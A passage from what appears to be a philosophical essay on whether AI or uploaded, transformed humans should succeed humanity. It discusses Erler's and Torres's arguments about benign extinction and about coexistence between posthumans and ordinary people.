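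Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. He points out that a hostile superintelligence could interfere with the plan, and that any friendly AI capable of protecting the successors from it could presumably protect humans too. But he grants that it may be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

Erler doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He thinks few people would choose to live longer if they had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. A world of such beings seems no better. This is persuasive about the value of the robots themselves, but if they really could bring back conscious life, they would be worth building for that reason alone.

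The case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and stronger still if they were the same people. Erler describes a "benign" extinction in which humanity disappears but every individual survives as a member of a new, posthuman species. Someone who cares only about individuals would hardly consider this a loss, but a defender of the species would still count it as the end of humanity, as in the dwindling case.

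### Transformed humans as successors

Some people already hope for a future like the philosophers' example of benign extinction. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that recent attention to people who want AI to succeed humanity has obscured a larger group who want transformed humans to do so. According to Torres, many influential people in Silicon Valley reject autonomous AI successors and hope instead to merge with machines or upload their minds, so that whatever takes over is an extension of themselves. Torres thinks the two camps disagree only about which kind of extinction is best.

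Torres distinguishes the replacement view, that posthumans should take humanity's place, from the coexistence view, that they should live alongside it. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans but would still consume resources, so they would soon die out.

Some of the evidence about what people want is thin. Torres quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but adds that Amodei would probably never publicly say that the species should die out. Someone can expect or even welcome uploading without wanting everyone else to disappear. The prediction about coexistence is also too confident. People keep many things they have no use for, and posthumans who were once human might have parents or friends who never changed. But Torres is right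 that good intentions at the start wouldn't guarantee coexistence centuries later, when the posthumans might no longer remember why they had agreed to share.

The essay's best point is that if humanity's value lies in the species or its way of life, a world of uploads who have forgotten both is as much a loss as a world of AIs. Someone who objects only to the AIs must care about something else, such as the survival of particular people or the fact that the successors used to be human.

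There is still a good reason to treat the two threats differently. Declining to build digital minds wrongs none of them, but forbidding uploading stops living people from doing something they want to do with their own bodies, perhaps to escape a fatal disease. A defender of humanity who respects that freedom can't oppose transformed successors the way she opposes artificial ones. But she can insist that nobody should have to change to earn a living or have a say in government, and that those who stay as they are should keep enough land and power to raise children who can make the same choice.
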